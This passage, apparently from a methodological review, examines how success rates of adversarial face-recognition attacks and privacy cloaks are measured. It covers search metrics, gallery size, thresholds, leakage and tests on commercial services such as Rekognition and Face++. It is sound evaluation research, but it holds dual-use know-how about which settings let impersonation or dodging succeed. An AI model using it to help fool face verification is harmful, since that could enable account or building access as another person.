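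Unintended matches can involve people other than the source. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) considers an image that humans see as person A and that the system should match to B but not to C. An image that matches B may also match C, because some faces, known as master faces, match many people. The paper therefore specifies the people to match and the people to avoid as two separate sets. An evaluator can likewise report success for each set and for both together.

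### One named target or any of several

TIP-IM can choose among ten targets as it alters a photograph, and Yang and colleagues count the attack as successful if any of the ten appears in the first N results. This measure suits a privacy user who doesn't mind which target the system returns, or an intruder who can enter a building as any of ten employees. For a thief who needs access to one person's account, the relevant measure is the success rate for that person.

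The difference can be large at N = 1, because only one person can come first. TIP-IM's Rank-1-T of 69.8% on MobileFace is the sum of ten shares, one for each target, so the average target came first for just under 7% of the photographs. An attack aimed at one target from the start could have a different success rate, because TIP-IM could switch to an easier target. Measuring success against a specific person requires a separate run.

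Allowing more targets also raises the success rate expected by chance. If a search ordered 1,000 people at random, with one image each, it would put a named target first 0.1% of the time and in the top five 0.5% of the time. With ten allowed targets, at least one would rank first 1% of the time and in the top five about 5% of the time. Unaltered probes provide a better baseline than random ordering, but the evaluator has to score them against the same ten targets.

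TIP-IM's formal goal is for a target to be closer to the probe than every image of the source. Unlike Rank-1-T, this goal ignores distractors. Suppose a distractor scores 0.50, a target 0.45 and the source 0.40. The photograph meets the formal goal and passes Rank-1-UT, but it fails Rank-1-T. The share of photographs that meet the goal must lie between Rank-1-T and Rank-1-UT, or between 13.2% and 85.2% on SphereFace.

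### Similar names for different counts

Suppose an evaluator searches with 100 altered photographs, and the top match is the source for 30, a target for 45 and a distractor for 25. Three common types of metric would give three different percentages for these results.

| Name | Event it normally counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 accuracy | The source comes first | 30% |
| Rank-1-T | A target comes first | 45% |
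| Rank-1-UT, or Top-1 protection success | Anyone except the source comes first | 70% |

People who test recognisers use Rank-1 accuracy to describe how well a recogniser works, so a successful attack lowers it. Yang and colleagues, however, describe Rank-1-T as "Accuracy" and Rank-1-UT as "Misclassification", so high accuracy in their paper means that the attack has reached its target.

The meaning of "Top-1 protection success" is less settled. A paper that requires the protected photograph to match a target could use the term for what the table calls Rank-1-T, which would change the result in the example from 70% to 45%. A reader has to check whether a distractor in first place counts as protection.

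The TIP-IM paper shows why it matters to specify a success rate's metric and test setting. Its abstract claims a protection success rate above 95% against various recognition models, but its introduction limits the claim to white-box systems. In the black-box tests on LFW, TIP-IM's best results were 69.8% for Rank-1-T, 90.6% for Rank-5-T, 87.0% for Rank-1-UT and 81.8% for Rank-5-UT.

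## How the gallery, the probes and the targets change the result

A target who ranks first among 500 strangers may rank tenth among 10,000, even though the altered photograph and its similarity to the target are the same. The evaluator decides how many strangers to include, how many photographs of each person to store, which images to alter and which people to use as targets. Any of these choices can change the result more than switching from one attack to another.

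### More distractors, lower rank

Suppose a gallery holds one photograph of the target, none of the source, and M distractors. Let p be the probability that a given distractor is more similar to the altered photograph than the target is. If the distractors are independent and share the same p, the chance that none of them outranks the target is

Rank-1-T = (1 − p)^M

The target is in the first five when at most four distractors outrank it:

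Rank-5-T = Σₖ C(M, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(M − k), for k from 0 to 4

Here C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k distractors out of M. The table gives both rates for p = 0.001.

| Distractors | Rank-1-T | Rank-5-T |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60.6% | 99.98% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| 2,000 | 13.5% | 94.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 44.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 2.9% |

By Rank-5-T, the attack looks perfect with 500 distractors and nearly useless with 10,000.

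If strangers score against the altered photograph as they would against an ordinary one, p is the false match rate (FMR) at a threshold equal to the target's similarity. A photograph that only just passes a 1% FMR threshold therefore has a p of about 0.01. Among 500 distractors, its target would rank first in 0.7% of searches and in the top five in about 44%. An attack could have an ASR of 100% at that threshold and still almost never put the target first in a small gallery.

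Real success rates fall more slowly than the formula suggests as the gallery grows. Yang and colleagues repeated their LFW test of TIP-IM on MegaFace, with a gallery of over 50,000 images instead of about 10,000. For photographs prepared on ArcFace, the mean black-box Rank-1-T fell from 36.6% to 31.6%, and Rank-5-T from 58.1% to 47.2%. On CosFace, a distractor had ranked first in 72.6% of the LFW searches. With five times as many distractors and a common p, the targets should have ranked first in almost no searches. Rank-1-T was instead 11.1%, compared with 11.4% on LFW.

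The people and photographs changed along with the gallery size, so these figures can't isolate its effect. But the drop is probably small because p varies widely between photographs. Suppose 10% of the altered photographs have a p of one in a million and the rest have a p of one in 100. Rank-1-T is then 10.6% with 500 distractors, 9.9% with 10,000 and 9.5% with 50,000. The first group nearly always succeeds and the second nearly always fails, so the gallery size hardly matters. An evaluator can measure the effect of gallery size by repeating the search with random subsets of the distractors and plotting the success rate against the number of distractors.

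The distractors are also not independent, because many show the same person. The LFW gallery held about 10,000 images of a little over 1,000 people. A lookalike with six photographs in the gallery can fill the first five places and push the target out of the top five, even though only one person ranks above the target.

The formula also leaves out the source, whose photographs can push the target down in the same way.

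For dodging, a larger gallery has the opposite effect. Let q be the probability that a distractor outranks the only photograph of the source. Under the same assumptions,

Rank-1-UT = 1 − (1 − q)^M

With q = 0.0001, this gives 4.9% for 500 distractors and 63.2% for 10,000. The same altered photograph therefore looks worse at impersonation and better at dodging in the larger gallery. Unaltered photographs also count as dodging more often when there are more distractors, so a baseline measured in a small gallery doesn't apply to a large one.

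### False matches in a whole search

The same arithmetic applies to match thresholds. If an unaltered probe shows someone who is not in the gallery, the chance that at least one of M strangers exceeds the threshold is

1 − (1 − FMR)^M

| FMR per comparison | Searches with a false match, 500 images | Searches with a false match, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 39.4% | almost 100% |
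| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% | 63.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.05% | 1.0% |

At the 1% FMR that most of the makeup papers use, almost every search of a 500-image gallery returns at least one stranger, even without an attack. A privacy tool therefore achieves very little by making such a system return somebody else.

An operator who wants few false matches therefore needs a much stricter FMR, and the altered photograph then has to pass a higher threshold.

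The table assumes independent comparisons. In practice, some faces resemble many others, so false matches tend to cluster in the same searches. The average number of false matches stays the same, but fewer searches contain at least one.

### Several photographs of the same person

A system that stores several photographs of each person may accept a probe that matches any one of them, or it may average the probe's similarities to all of them. Parlayıcı and colleagues calibrated IR152 for both rules on whole photographs, allowing 1% of strangers to match.

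| Photographs stored | Threshold when the best match decides | Threshold when the average decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| 4 | 0.296 | 0.133 |
| 9 | 0.322 | 0.103 |

The first threshold rises because a stranger has more chances to match. If the comparisons were independent, the system would have to cut the FMR of each to about 0.25% for four photographs and 0.11% for nine. The second threshold falls because one unusually high similarity has less effect on an average.

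Suppose an altered photograph's best similarity to nine pictures of the target is 0.25. An evaluator who reuses the single-picture threshold of 0.228 counts a successful impersonation, but at the correct threshold of 0.322 the attack fails. For dodging, the lower threshold makes success look rarer instead. (The preprint's supplement says in one place that the lower threshold would make dodging look easier, which contradicts its own definition of success.)

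The rule also changes the measured dodging rate. The next table gives the rates on aligned CelebA-HQ crops, calculated from the whole-photograph rates and the losses the team reports. Each rule has its own threshold at a 1% FMR.

| What the altered photograph is compared with | MI-FGSM | SSM-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Its own original | 37.2% | 90.0% |
| The average of the person's other photographs | 30.8% | 80.1% |
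| The best match among the person's other photographs | 64.6% | 96.0% |

MI-FGSM's dodging rate more than doubles from the second row to the third, although the altered files are the same. Some of the increase may come from photographs that would have failed to match at the stricter threshold even without an attack.

The calibration may also have made the best-match threshold too strict. Its 500 people contributed one photograph each, so a stranger's gallery of nine images showed nine different people. Nine photographs of one person resemble each other, which gives a stranger fewer independent chances to match. The correct threshold is therefore probably a little lower, and so is the true dodging rate.

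### What published tests put in the gallery

*OPOM* (Zhong and Deng, 2022) and *AdvCloak* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), two privacy tools from overlapping teams, share a search test that differs from the one for TIP-IM. *OPOM* computes one pattern of pixel changes per person, called a mask, which that person can add to every photograph. *AdvCloak* trains a network to produce such masks. Both tools are designed for dodging, so neither has a target. The table compares their test with three others.

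| Test | Searches or comparisons | Gallery | Photographs of the source | Photographs of the target | Altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM on LFW | 500, one per person | About 10,000 images | All the person's other images | Several for each of ten targets | Probe |
| OPOM and AdvCloak, ordinary people | 10,000, covering 500 people | 10,000 distractors and one source image | One at a time | None | Probe |
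| OPOM and AdvCloak, celebrities | 45,000, covering 500 people | 13,233 LFW images and one source image | One at a time | None | Probe |
| Parlayıcı and colleagues' test of several photographs (2026) | 142 people | No distractors | One to nine | None | Probe |
| AMT-GAN on CelebA-HQ | 1,000 | None, because the test is one-to-one | None | One of four targets per probe | Probe |

TIP-IM's test is harder for a privacy tool than the OPOM test because its gallery holds more source photographs. Suppose an altered photograph has an 80% chance of keeping any one source photograph out of first place. With one source photograph in the gallery, Rank-1-UT is 80%. With five, it would be 0.8⁵, or 33%, if the chances were independent. Because photographs of one person tend to score alike, the real figure would lie between the two.

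In the OPOM test, each person has five test photographs. Each photograph goes into the gallery in turn while the other four serve as probes, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 searches per person and 10,000 in all. This keeps one poor gallery photograph from deciding a person's result. But the searches involve only 2,500 altered photographs and 500 masks, so they provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent searches would.

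Zhong and Deng also want the recogniser to identify nearly all the unaltered probes, because someone the system already fails to recognise needs no protection. They chose people with at least 15 or 20 correctly labelled photographs. This keeps the baseline close to zero, but picking easily recognised probes also makes dodging harder than it would be with random social media pictures.

The people and photographs used affected the result more than the tool did. Liu and colleagues tested both tools on both datasets, with masks of equal overall strength. The table gives the mean Top-1 protection rate over six recognisers for masks prepared on ArcFace. This rate is the share of searches in which the source did not come first.

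| Tool, best comparable version | Ordinary people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| OPOM | 71.3% | 58.0% |
| AdvCloak | 79.8% | 66.4% |

Changing the dataset lowered both rates by about 13 percentage points, while the two tools differed by about 8 points on either dataset. The celebrity gallery is larger, which by itself should have raised these rates, so the drop must come from the people, their photographs or the kind of distractor.

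The choice of distractors can affect the result because photographs from one source can share lighting, framing or image quality. If the distractors look very different from the probes, they may rank above the person's own picture less often. Zhong and Deng therefore used the LFW images, many of which show well-known people, as distractors for the celebrities.

### Altering the probe or altering the gallery

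All the tests in the table alter the probe. Zhong and Deng, like Liu and colleagues, assume that an unauthorised company has already collected clean photographs of the user, who wants to keep new photographs from being linked to the old ones. The user can't change the old photographs, so the gallery stays clean.

LowKey does the reverse. Its users post altered photographs, a company collects them for its gallery, and someone later searches with a clean picture, such as one taken in the street. Parlayıcı and colleagues report that the LowKey team measured whether the right person was the first match or among the first 50.

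For a single pair of images the direction makes no difference, because the cosine of two embeddings is the same in either order. In a search it matters for three reasons:

- With an altered gallery, one forgotten photograph can undo the protection. If nine of a user's ten stored pictures are altered, a clean probe can still match the tenth. With an altered probe, all ten stored pictures are clean, but the evaluator has to alter only one image per search.
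- The distractors compete with a different image. An altered probe may resemble strangers more or less than an ordinary photograph does, while a clean probe's similarities to the strangers are the same as without an attack.
- In a targeted attack, the mistake affects different people. An altered probe makes a search for the user return the target. An altered gallery picture stored under the user's name may make a search for the target return the user.

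A success rate for altered probes therefore doesn't predict how well the same tool works when the altered photographs are in the gallery. Someone who posts altered photographs for years will eventually face both situations, and a third in which the probe and the gallery picture are both altered. If the tool moved both towards the same target, they would probably resemble each other. The company could then link the user's photographs to one another, even if it didn't have the right name.

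### When the attacker's own picture is in the gallery

The gallery should not contain the photograph of the target that the attacker used to prepare the altered image, unless the evaluator wants to test an attacker who knows exactly which picture the system stores. Including it by mistake causes leakage, meaning that information from the preparation enters the test.

A search can be even more sensitive to leakage than the one-to-one tests above, in which most attacks did far worse on fresh pictures of the target. If the gallery holds ten pictures of the target and one of them is leaked, the leak affects only one in ten separate comparisons. But a search ranks the target by their best-placed picture, so the leaked picture alone can put the target first.

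The TIP-IM and OPOM tests both keep the pictures used to prepare the attack out of the gallery. In the OPOM test, Zhong and Deng use up to ten photographs of a person to compute the mask, and five or ten different ones to test it.

*Flux-Guard* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't make this separation. It defines success as ranking first the same picture that the attack moves the photograph towards. An evaluator who followed this definition literally would store that picture in the gallery. The definition would also count a search as a failure if another picture of the target ranked first, even though the system would have returned the intended person.

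Computer-generated targets make leakage hard to avoid. A real target has many photographs, but a generated face may exist in only one. Unless the evaluator generates more pictures of that face, the gallery has to use the same picture as the attacker. For a privacy service that supplies its own generated target and controls no galleries, it may be more useful to test whether the protected photograph avoids matching both the source and real strangers.

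Leaving the source's original photograph in the gallery can also distort the result. If the attack only moves the image towards a target, the original usually makes the test harder, because no other picture of the source is likely to be as similar to the attacked image. If the attack moves the image away from its original, including the original can make the test easier. For instance, some of Croft and colleagues' LowKey photographs were much less similar to their originals than unrelated faces usually are to each other. Other pictures of the same person might be more similar to the attacked photographs.

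The recogniser's training data can also overlap with the test data. Zhong and Deng chose celebrities who do not appear in MS-Celeb-1M or LFW. Yang and colleagues took their ten targets from MS-Celeb-1M, the source of many recognisers' training data. Yang and colleagues state that the people in their tests are not in the training sets, but anyone who repeats the test with another recogniser has to check this again.

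Copies of a photograph under different file names are easier to find, because the evaluator can compare the embeddings of all the unaltered preparation pictures with those of the gallery and inspect every pair with a similarity near 1.

### Some targets are easier than others

An attack can succeed with one target and fail with another, even when it starts from the same photograph. *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (Li, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) studied how much an attacker has to change an image to impersonate different targets. The study used VGG-Face, a recogniser that assigns each photograph to one of 2,622 celebrities, and a dataset with about 1,000 images of each. The attacker had full access to the recogniser.

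The attack kept altering the image until VGG-Face returned the target. With no limit on the changes, it could reach any target, so a plain success rate would have shown no difference between people. Li and colleagues instead recorded the noise level, the root-mean-square change per colour value on the 0–255 scale, and judged noise above about 2 easy to see. They defined an attacker's success rate as the share of targets the attacker could reach within a given noise limit.

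In one example, a photograph of the writer Michael Crichton needed little change to pass as the actor A. J. Buckley, but visible noise to pass as the actor Boris Kodjoe. In a comparison of several attackers, all pale-skinned men, impersonating other pale-skinned men generally took the least noise. Every attacker needed high noise to impersonate one of the targets, possibly because of a difference in gender. Five other targets also required more noise, which Li and colleagues attribute to skin colour, age or both. They conclude from the wider study that skin colour, gender and age all affect, to different extents, which targets an attacker can impersonate without visible changes.

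That comparison can't show whether some targets are hard for everyone to impersonate or only for people who look different from them, because its attackers were so alike. If similarity between the two people matters, an evaluator who pairs attackers with targets of the same gender, age group and skin colour would get a higher success rate than one who pairs them at random. Same-group pairs also tend to be more similar before any alteration, so the rate without an attack would probably be higher too.

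VGG-Face also chooses from a fixed list of people, whereas the recognisers in most later tests compare embeddings, so the size of each effect may differ on those systems. The result is still a good reason to publish the success rate for each target, along with a basic description of the source–target pairs.

Yang and colleagues also replaced their ten real targets with faces generated by StyleGAN and kept the other settings. Rank-1-T on CosFace rose to 49.6%, from at most 12.4% with real targets. On ArcFace it fell to 12.2%, from 34.2% and 44.0% in the two black-box tests with real targets. The paper doesn't name the surrogate model used for the generated targets, so a different surrogate may explain part of these changes.

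In the same paper, success also rose as TIP-IM could choose from more targets, then levelled off. Yang and colleagues consider ten targets sufficient.

### Four targets and a thousand probes

The 1,000 photographs in the usual CelebA-HQ test are enough to measure the success rate for its four targets quite precisely, but they provide much less evidence of how well the attack would work against any other target.

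Let T be the number of targets, n the total number of altered photographs, and s the standard deviation of the true success rate between targets. If the evaluator draws the targets at random and gives each the same number of photographs, the standard error of the overall rate, its typical distance from the rate over all possible targets, is approximately

√(s² / T + w / n)

Here w is the average of r(1 − r) over the targets, where r is the success rate for one target. More photographs reduce the second term but have no effect on the first.

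Suppose the average success rate is 50% and the rates for individual targets have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then s² = 0.04 and w = 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21.

| Design | Altered photographs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 targets, 250 photographs each | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 4 targets, 25,000 photographs each | 100,000 | 10.0 points |
| 20 targets, 50 photographs each | 1,000 | 4.7 points |
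| 100 targets, 10 photographs each | 1,000 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 targets, 1 photograph each | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

With four targets, using a hundred times as many photographs lowers the standard error by only 0.1 points. The 1,000 photographs in the first row carry about as much information about other targets as 24 photographs that each have a different target. Spreading the same 1,000 photographs over 100 targets cuts the standard error to a quarter.

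The spread of 20 points is an assumption. If the spread were 10 points, the standard error for the usual design would be about 5 points, and having only four targets would be less of a problem. Researchers can estimate the spread from their own data if they keep the results for each target separate, though four values give only a rough estimate.

Using many targets requires more training for some tools. A makeup tool that needs a separately trained network for each target would need 100 training runs for 100 targets, instead of four for four. An attack that adjusts each photograph individually needs no extra training, because it repeats the work for every photograph anyway. If a team can train networks for only four targets, it can at least choose people who differ in gender, age and skin colour, and limit its claims to those four.

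## Confidence scores from commercial face-comparison services

Success on four public recognisers is weak evidence about the systems that companies sell, so many papers add a test on a commercial service. The evaluator uploads two photographs, and the service returns a confidence score, which is higher when the two are more likely to show the same person. The provider discloses neither the recogniser nor the formula behind the score, so the evaluator has to work out what a given score means from measurements.

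### What the services return

Amazon Rekognition's CompareFaces returns a score from 0 to 100. According to Kim and colleagues, Amazon sets a default match threshold of 80 and recommends 99 or higher for law enforcement. Their paper gives no false match rate (FMR) for either threshold. Some papers divide Rekognition's scores by 100, so a threshold of 0.99 in one paper is the same as 99 in another.

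The documentation for Face++ Compare gives a threshold for a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, which Parlayıcı and colleagues checked on pairs of different people. In *Flux-Guard*, Wang and colleagues use Face++ and a service from Aliyun. They explain that a higher score means greater similarity but give no match threshold for either service.

Each provider converts similarity into a score in its own way, so a score of 60 on one service doesn't mean the same as 60 on another. The conversion can also be nonlinear. Two papers discussed below estimate Rekognition's conversion using an S-shaped curve. As similarity increases, the score on such a curve barely rises at the low and high ends, and rises quickly in between. An increase from 50 to 55 may therefore reflect a much smaller change in similarity than an increase from 94 to 99.

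A score of 60 also doesn't mean a 60% probability that the two photographs show the same person. That probability depends on how many strangers the system compares, which the service can't determine from two images. Suppose that 99% of genuine pairs and 0.1% of strangers reach a certain score. If half of all comparisons are genuine, 99.9% of the pairs that reach the score show the same person. In a search of 10,000 strangers and one genuine match, about ten strangers reach the score, so only about 9% of the pairs that reach it show the same person.

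### Mean scores and pass rates

Papers on privacy tools often show results from commercial services as a bar chart of mean confidence, with one bar for each method. Readers can't work out from the mean how many photographs would match. The table shows three invented sets of scores and a threshold of 70.

| Scores against the target | Mean | Share that passes 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Every photograph scores 60 | 60 | 0% |
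| Half score 95 and half score 25 | 60 | 50% |
| Every photograph scores 65 | 65 | 0% |

The first two sets have the same mean, but half the photographs in the second set match the target and none in the first do. The third set has the highest mean and would look best on a bar chart, although none of its photographs match.

The mean score limits the pass rate, which is the share of photographs that reach the threshold. On a scale from 0 to 100, with mean m and threshold t, the pass rate is at most m / t. If the mean is above the threshold, the pass rate is at least (m − t) / (100 − t). With a threshold of 70 and a mean of 60, the pass rate could be anywhere from 0% to 86%. With the same threshold and a mean of 80, it must be at least 33%.

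Wang and colleagues chart the mean scores of Flux-Guard and several other tools on Face++ and Aliyun, using photographs from CelebA-HQ and LADN. Flux-Guard's photographs have the highest mean scores against the target when tools are compared on the same service and dataset. The paper gives no pass rates for the services, so the means don't show how many photographs would pass as the target. Mean scores from Face++ can't be compared with those from Aliyun, since the two scales may differ. Le and Woo also report mean scores for MAP, and the same limits apply.

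Anyone who has the individual scores can avoid this problem by reporting the share of photographs that reach each of several thresholds. A curve of that share against the threshold lets readers find the pass rate at the threshold they use.

### Checking the thresholds on strangers

Parlayıcı and colleagues tested each of the two services on 300 pairs of unaltered photographs of different people. On Face++, five pairs (1.7%) matched at the threshold documented for a false match rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the expected number is 0.3. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate is 0.5% to 3.8%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

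The documentation may still be correct, because a provider measures its FMR on its own photographs, and the strangers in a research dataset may resemble each other more. But an evaluator who copied the documented figure would have described the test as much stricter than it was.

The team therefore set its own Face++ threshold, at which 1% of the 300 pairs matched. Only about three pairs determine that threshold, so its true FMR is uncertain. The threshold is higher than the documented one, which makes dodging easier, so the dodging rates below would be the same or lower at the documented threshold.

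Rekognition had the opposite problem, as the 300 pairs had a mean score of 0.94 out of 100 and none scored above 10. The measured FMR was therefore zero at every threshold from 10 to 90, with an upper confidence limit of 1.22%. These results are consistent with an FMR of 1% or less at all of them, but 300 pairs are too few to measure how much stricter 90 is than 10. The usual calibration for an FMR of 1% gave a threshold of 5.4, far below the default of 80.

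### Laboratory and service results for the same photographs

Parlayıcı and colleagues then submitted about 100 altered photographs per attack to both services. They ran dodging tests of MI-FGSM and their own SSM-Attack, each in its usual version and in a revised version designed to work on aligned crops as well as whole photographs. The laboratory figures are for IR152, the recogniser the team held out when preparing the photographs.

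| Attack | Laboratory, whole photograph | Laboratory, aligned crop | Face++, measured FMR of 1% | Rekognition, threshold of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| MI-FGSM, revised | 76.0% | 65.0% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| SSM-Attack | 100.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% | 18.0% |
| SSM-Attack, revised | 99.0% | 99.0% | 88.9% | 74.0% |

The aligned-crop figures differ from the Face++ rates by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and the whole-photograph figures differ by 31.7. For Rekognition, the average differences are 23.8 points for aligned crops and 48.2 for whole photographs.

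The close agreement for MI-FGSM on Face++, 13.0% against 13.1%, is probably partly luck. With 99 photographs, the confidence interval for the service's rate runs from 7.1% to 20.2%. The laboratory and the service also use different front ends and recognisers, and the effects of these two differences could partly cancel out.

Even the aligned-crop figure can be badly wrong. For the usual SSM-Attack, it was 72.0%, compared with 18.0% on Rekognition. SSM-Attack also scored 7 points higher than the revised MI-FGSM on aligned crops, but 36 points lower on Rekognition.

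SSM-Attack has a lower success rate on Rekognition than on Face++. The difference is more likely due to the alterations transferring less well to Rekognition's recogniser than to the thresholds. Rekognition's threshold of 80 is so far above the strangers' scores that its FMR is probably well below 1%, which should make dodging easier than on Face++.

### One set of scores at several thresholds

Because no Rekognition threshold corresponds clearly to an FMR of 1%, Parlayıcı and colleagues report the dodging rates at a range of thresholds. The table shows some of these rates, and its last row gives the mean score for each set of photographs.

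| Rekognition threshold | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM, revised | SSM-Attack | SSM-Attack, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| 10 | 0% | 9% | 7% | 21% |
| 50 | 5% | 38% | 10% | 53% |
| 80 | 8% | 54% | 18% | 74% |
| 90 | 13% | 65% | 32% | 78% |
| Mean score | 94.1 | 63.0 | 84.6 | 48.8 |

The revised SSM-Attack's dodging rate could be reported as 21% or 78%, depending on which of two thresholds is used, and no stranger in the sample reached either threshold. The rate at a threshold of 80 is the most useful single figure because 80 is the service's default. Someone who wanted to match the nominal 1% FMR of the laboratory tests might instead use a threshold of 5.4 and report 11%.

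A mean confidence score can be misleading, as it is for the revised MI-FGSM. Its mean is 63.0, well below the default threshold of 80, but Rekognition still matched 46% of the photographs at 80 and 35% at 90. Only 3% scored between 60 and 70, and most scored well below or well above the mean.

The apparent benefit of the revision also depends on the threshold. For SSM-Attack, the revision raised the dodging rate by 14 points at a threshold of 10, by 56 at 80 and by 46 at 90.

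### Impersonation on Rekognition

The threshold affects success rates on Rekognition most for attacks that generate a new face to pass as an enrolled person. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of over 93% at the default threshold. A 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues, from the same university group, reports 92.8% at a threshold of 99 for a newer attack, and quotes 13.9% at a threshold of 90 for a third attack, which members of the group published in 2024.

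| Attack | Target photographs | Threshold of 80 | Threshold of 90 | Threshold of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 attack, as first published | LFW | 27.0% | 13.9% | not given |
| 2024 attack, repeated in 2026 | LFW | 21.13% | 9.27% | 0.33% |
| 2025 attack, male faces | FairFace | 93.87% | not given | 13.70% |
| 2025 attack, male faces | LFW | 91.45% | not given | 5.95% |
| 2026 attack | LFW | 99.90% | 99.83% | 92.80% |

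The headline rates for the 2025 and 2026 attacks, 93% and 92.8%, apply to different thresholds and datasets, so they are not directly comparable. On LFW at a threshold of 99, the 2025 attack's rate is 5.95% and the 2026 attack's is 92.80%. The 2024 attack's rate of 13.9% on LFW at a threshold of 90 is also easy to confuse with the 2025 attack's rate of 13.70% on FairFace at a threshold of 99.

Even the LFW rows describe slightly different tasks. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper, the generated face must match the target and also have a chosen attribute that the target lacks. In the rows above, the targets are not male, and the service's own classifier must label the generated face as male. A face that matched the target but wasn't classified as male counted as a failure, so the share that matched may be higher than the success rate. In the 2026 attack, the generated face only has to match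 the target. Both attacks could use 100 scores from the service for each target, so that limit doesn't explain the difference in results.

The attribute requirement is unlikely to explain most of the gap at 99. The 2025 attack met both conditions 91.45% of the time at a threshold of 80, so the classifier can't have rejected more than 8.55% of the faces. Most of the failures at 99 must therefore be faces that scored between 80 and 99.

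A loose threshold can also hide differences between versions of one attack. Kim and colleagues tested the 2026 attack with two other face generators. At a threshold of 80, all three versions had success rates between 99.43% and 99.90% on LFW. At 99, the main version's rate was still 92.80%, but the two alternatives fell to 53.92% and 56.10%.

The choice of confidence threshold can change which attack ranks higher. Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper includes a version of the attack that uses no scores from Rekognition. With male faces and LFW targets, this version succeeded 47.96% of the time at a threshold of 80, about half as often as the main version. At a threshold of 99, it succeeded slightly more often than the main version, at 7.06% compared with 5.95%.

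These rates are for generated faces, but the 2025 paper also tests Salar and colleagues' tool, which alters an existing photograph. On CelebA-HQ, photographs altered with it matched the target on Rekognition 29.86% of the time at a confidence threshold of 80 and 3.41% at 99. Wang and colleagues list the same tool with an average success rate of 78.2% on the four standard recognisers. The sources, targets and thresholds differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the service alone, but it is still a reason not to use the standard test to predict how a privacy tool will do on Rekognition.

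### When the service changes

A provider can replace the recogniser behind a service without changing the service's name. This may explain why the 2024 attack had lower success rates when Kim and colleagues repeated it in 2026. At a threshold of 80, its success rate fell from 27.0% to 21.13% on LFW and from 29.6% to 15.53% on AgeDB.

They suggest that a model change may have caused the drop. Their tests used version 7 of Rekognition's face model, which Amazon announced in December 2023, and the original tests probably used version 6, from May 2022. However, they also rewrote the attack code, so differences in the code could explain some or all of the drop. The published figures aren't enough to separate the two causes.

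The repeated figures are the better baseline for the 2026 attack because both attacks are then tested on the same version of the service. The original figures still describe what the earlier attack achieved at the time.

An evaluator can detect such changes by submitting a small set of control pairs at the start and end of every test. These are pairs of unaltered photographs, some showing the same person and some showing two different people. If their scores change between two sessions, the service or the way the evaluator submits images has changed, and the results from those sessions shouldn't be averaged together. The set should include pairs with middling scores, because scores near 0 or 100 may hardly move even if the recogniser changes.

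### The service's own front end

Commercial services detect and align faces themselves, so the evaluator should upload the finished photograph as a user would post it. Uploading an aligned crop would test a different image, and the service would detect and align the face again. Cropping could also remove the context that the detector needs to find the face.

Services may find no face in some altered photographs. Those photographs still count as successes for dodging and failures for impersonation, but they have no score, so the mean score covers only the faces that the service could process. Network errors and exceeded usage limits reveal nothing about the photograph, so the evaluator should submit those images again and log these errors separately from failures to find a face.

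Kim and colleagues report that Rekognition detected every one of their generated faces, although the images were only 128 by 128 pixels. Their success rates on Rekognition therefore reflect only the comparison step. They also uploaded the files directly, so their results don't cover a camera, a printed image or a check for fake faces.

### Comparison or search

A service may offer both one-to-one comparison and search, but their results aren't interchangeable. For example, Yang and colleagues' Rank-1-T and Rank-5-T on Tencent's search service can't be compared with pass rates on Rekognition's CompareFaces.

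The choice also affects how many strangers an evaluator can afford to test. According to Kim and colleagues, Rekognition's search function compares a photograph with every face in a stored collection and returns up to 4,096 scores per call. Each call costs the same as one comparison of two faces.

An evaluator can store one photograph of each of 1,000 strangers and search the collection with each photograph in turn. After the evaluator removes duplicates and self-matches, these 1,000 calls give scores for 499,500 pairs. Comparing the pairs one at a time would take 499,500 calls. About 50 of these pairs should exceed the threshold for an FMR of one in 10,000. A sample of 300 pairs is too small even to distinguish a threshold of 10 from one of 90.

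Before using search scores to set a threshold for comparisons, the evaluator should submit some pairs to both the search and comparison functions and check that the scores agree. The search also has to return low scores. If it omits pairs below a minimum score, the evaluator can still count the matches above that minimum but can't calculate percentiles that fall below it.

### What to record

Nobody can rerun a test on a model that the provider has withdrawn, so the evaluator's records may be the only way to check the result later. They should include:

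- **The date of every session.** The publication date isn't enough, because a paper may appear long after the tests. Kim and colleagues had to infer the model version behind the 2024 results from a conference deadline.
- **The endpoint and its settings.** "Rekognition" could mean comparison or search, and a minimum-score setting can hide failed matches.
- **The model version.** If the provider doesn't disclose one, the control pairs are the only evidence of whether the model changed.
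- **The files as submitted.** Resizing or compressing a photograph before upload can weaken the alteration.
- **The raw score for every pair.** With these, a reader can calculate the pass rate at any threshold. The record should also show which photographs had no detected face and which images each score compares.
- **Scores for unaltered strangers.** For impersonation, these should include each source's unaltered photograph against its assigned target, as well as a larger set of strangers for estimating the FMR.
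- **Scores for genuine pairs.** These should be different photographs of the same person. They show how many legitimate users a threshold would reject and how often dodging would appear to succeed without an attack.

Genuine pairs, meaning two real photographs of the same person, matter most at strict thresholds. In some of Kim and colleagues' examples, the generated face scored higher against the target's stored photograph than a second real photograph of the target did. At a threshold of 99, 92.80% of the generated faces passed, but the table of Rekognition results has no row for genuine pairs, so it doesn't show how many real users would fail at that threshold.

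## Deciding whether two published results can be compared

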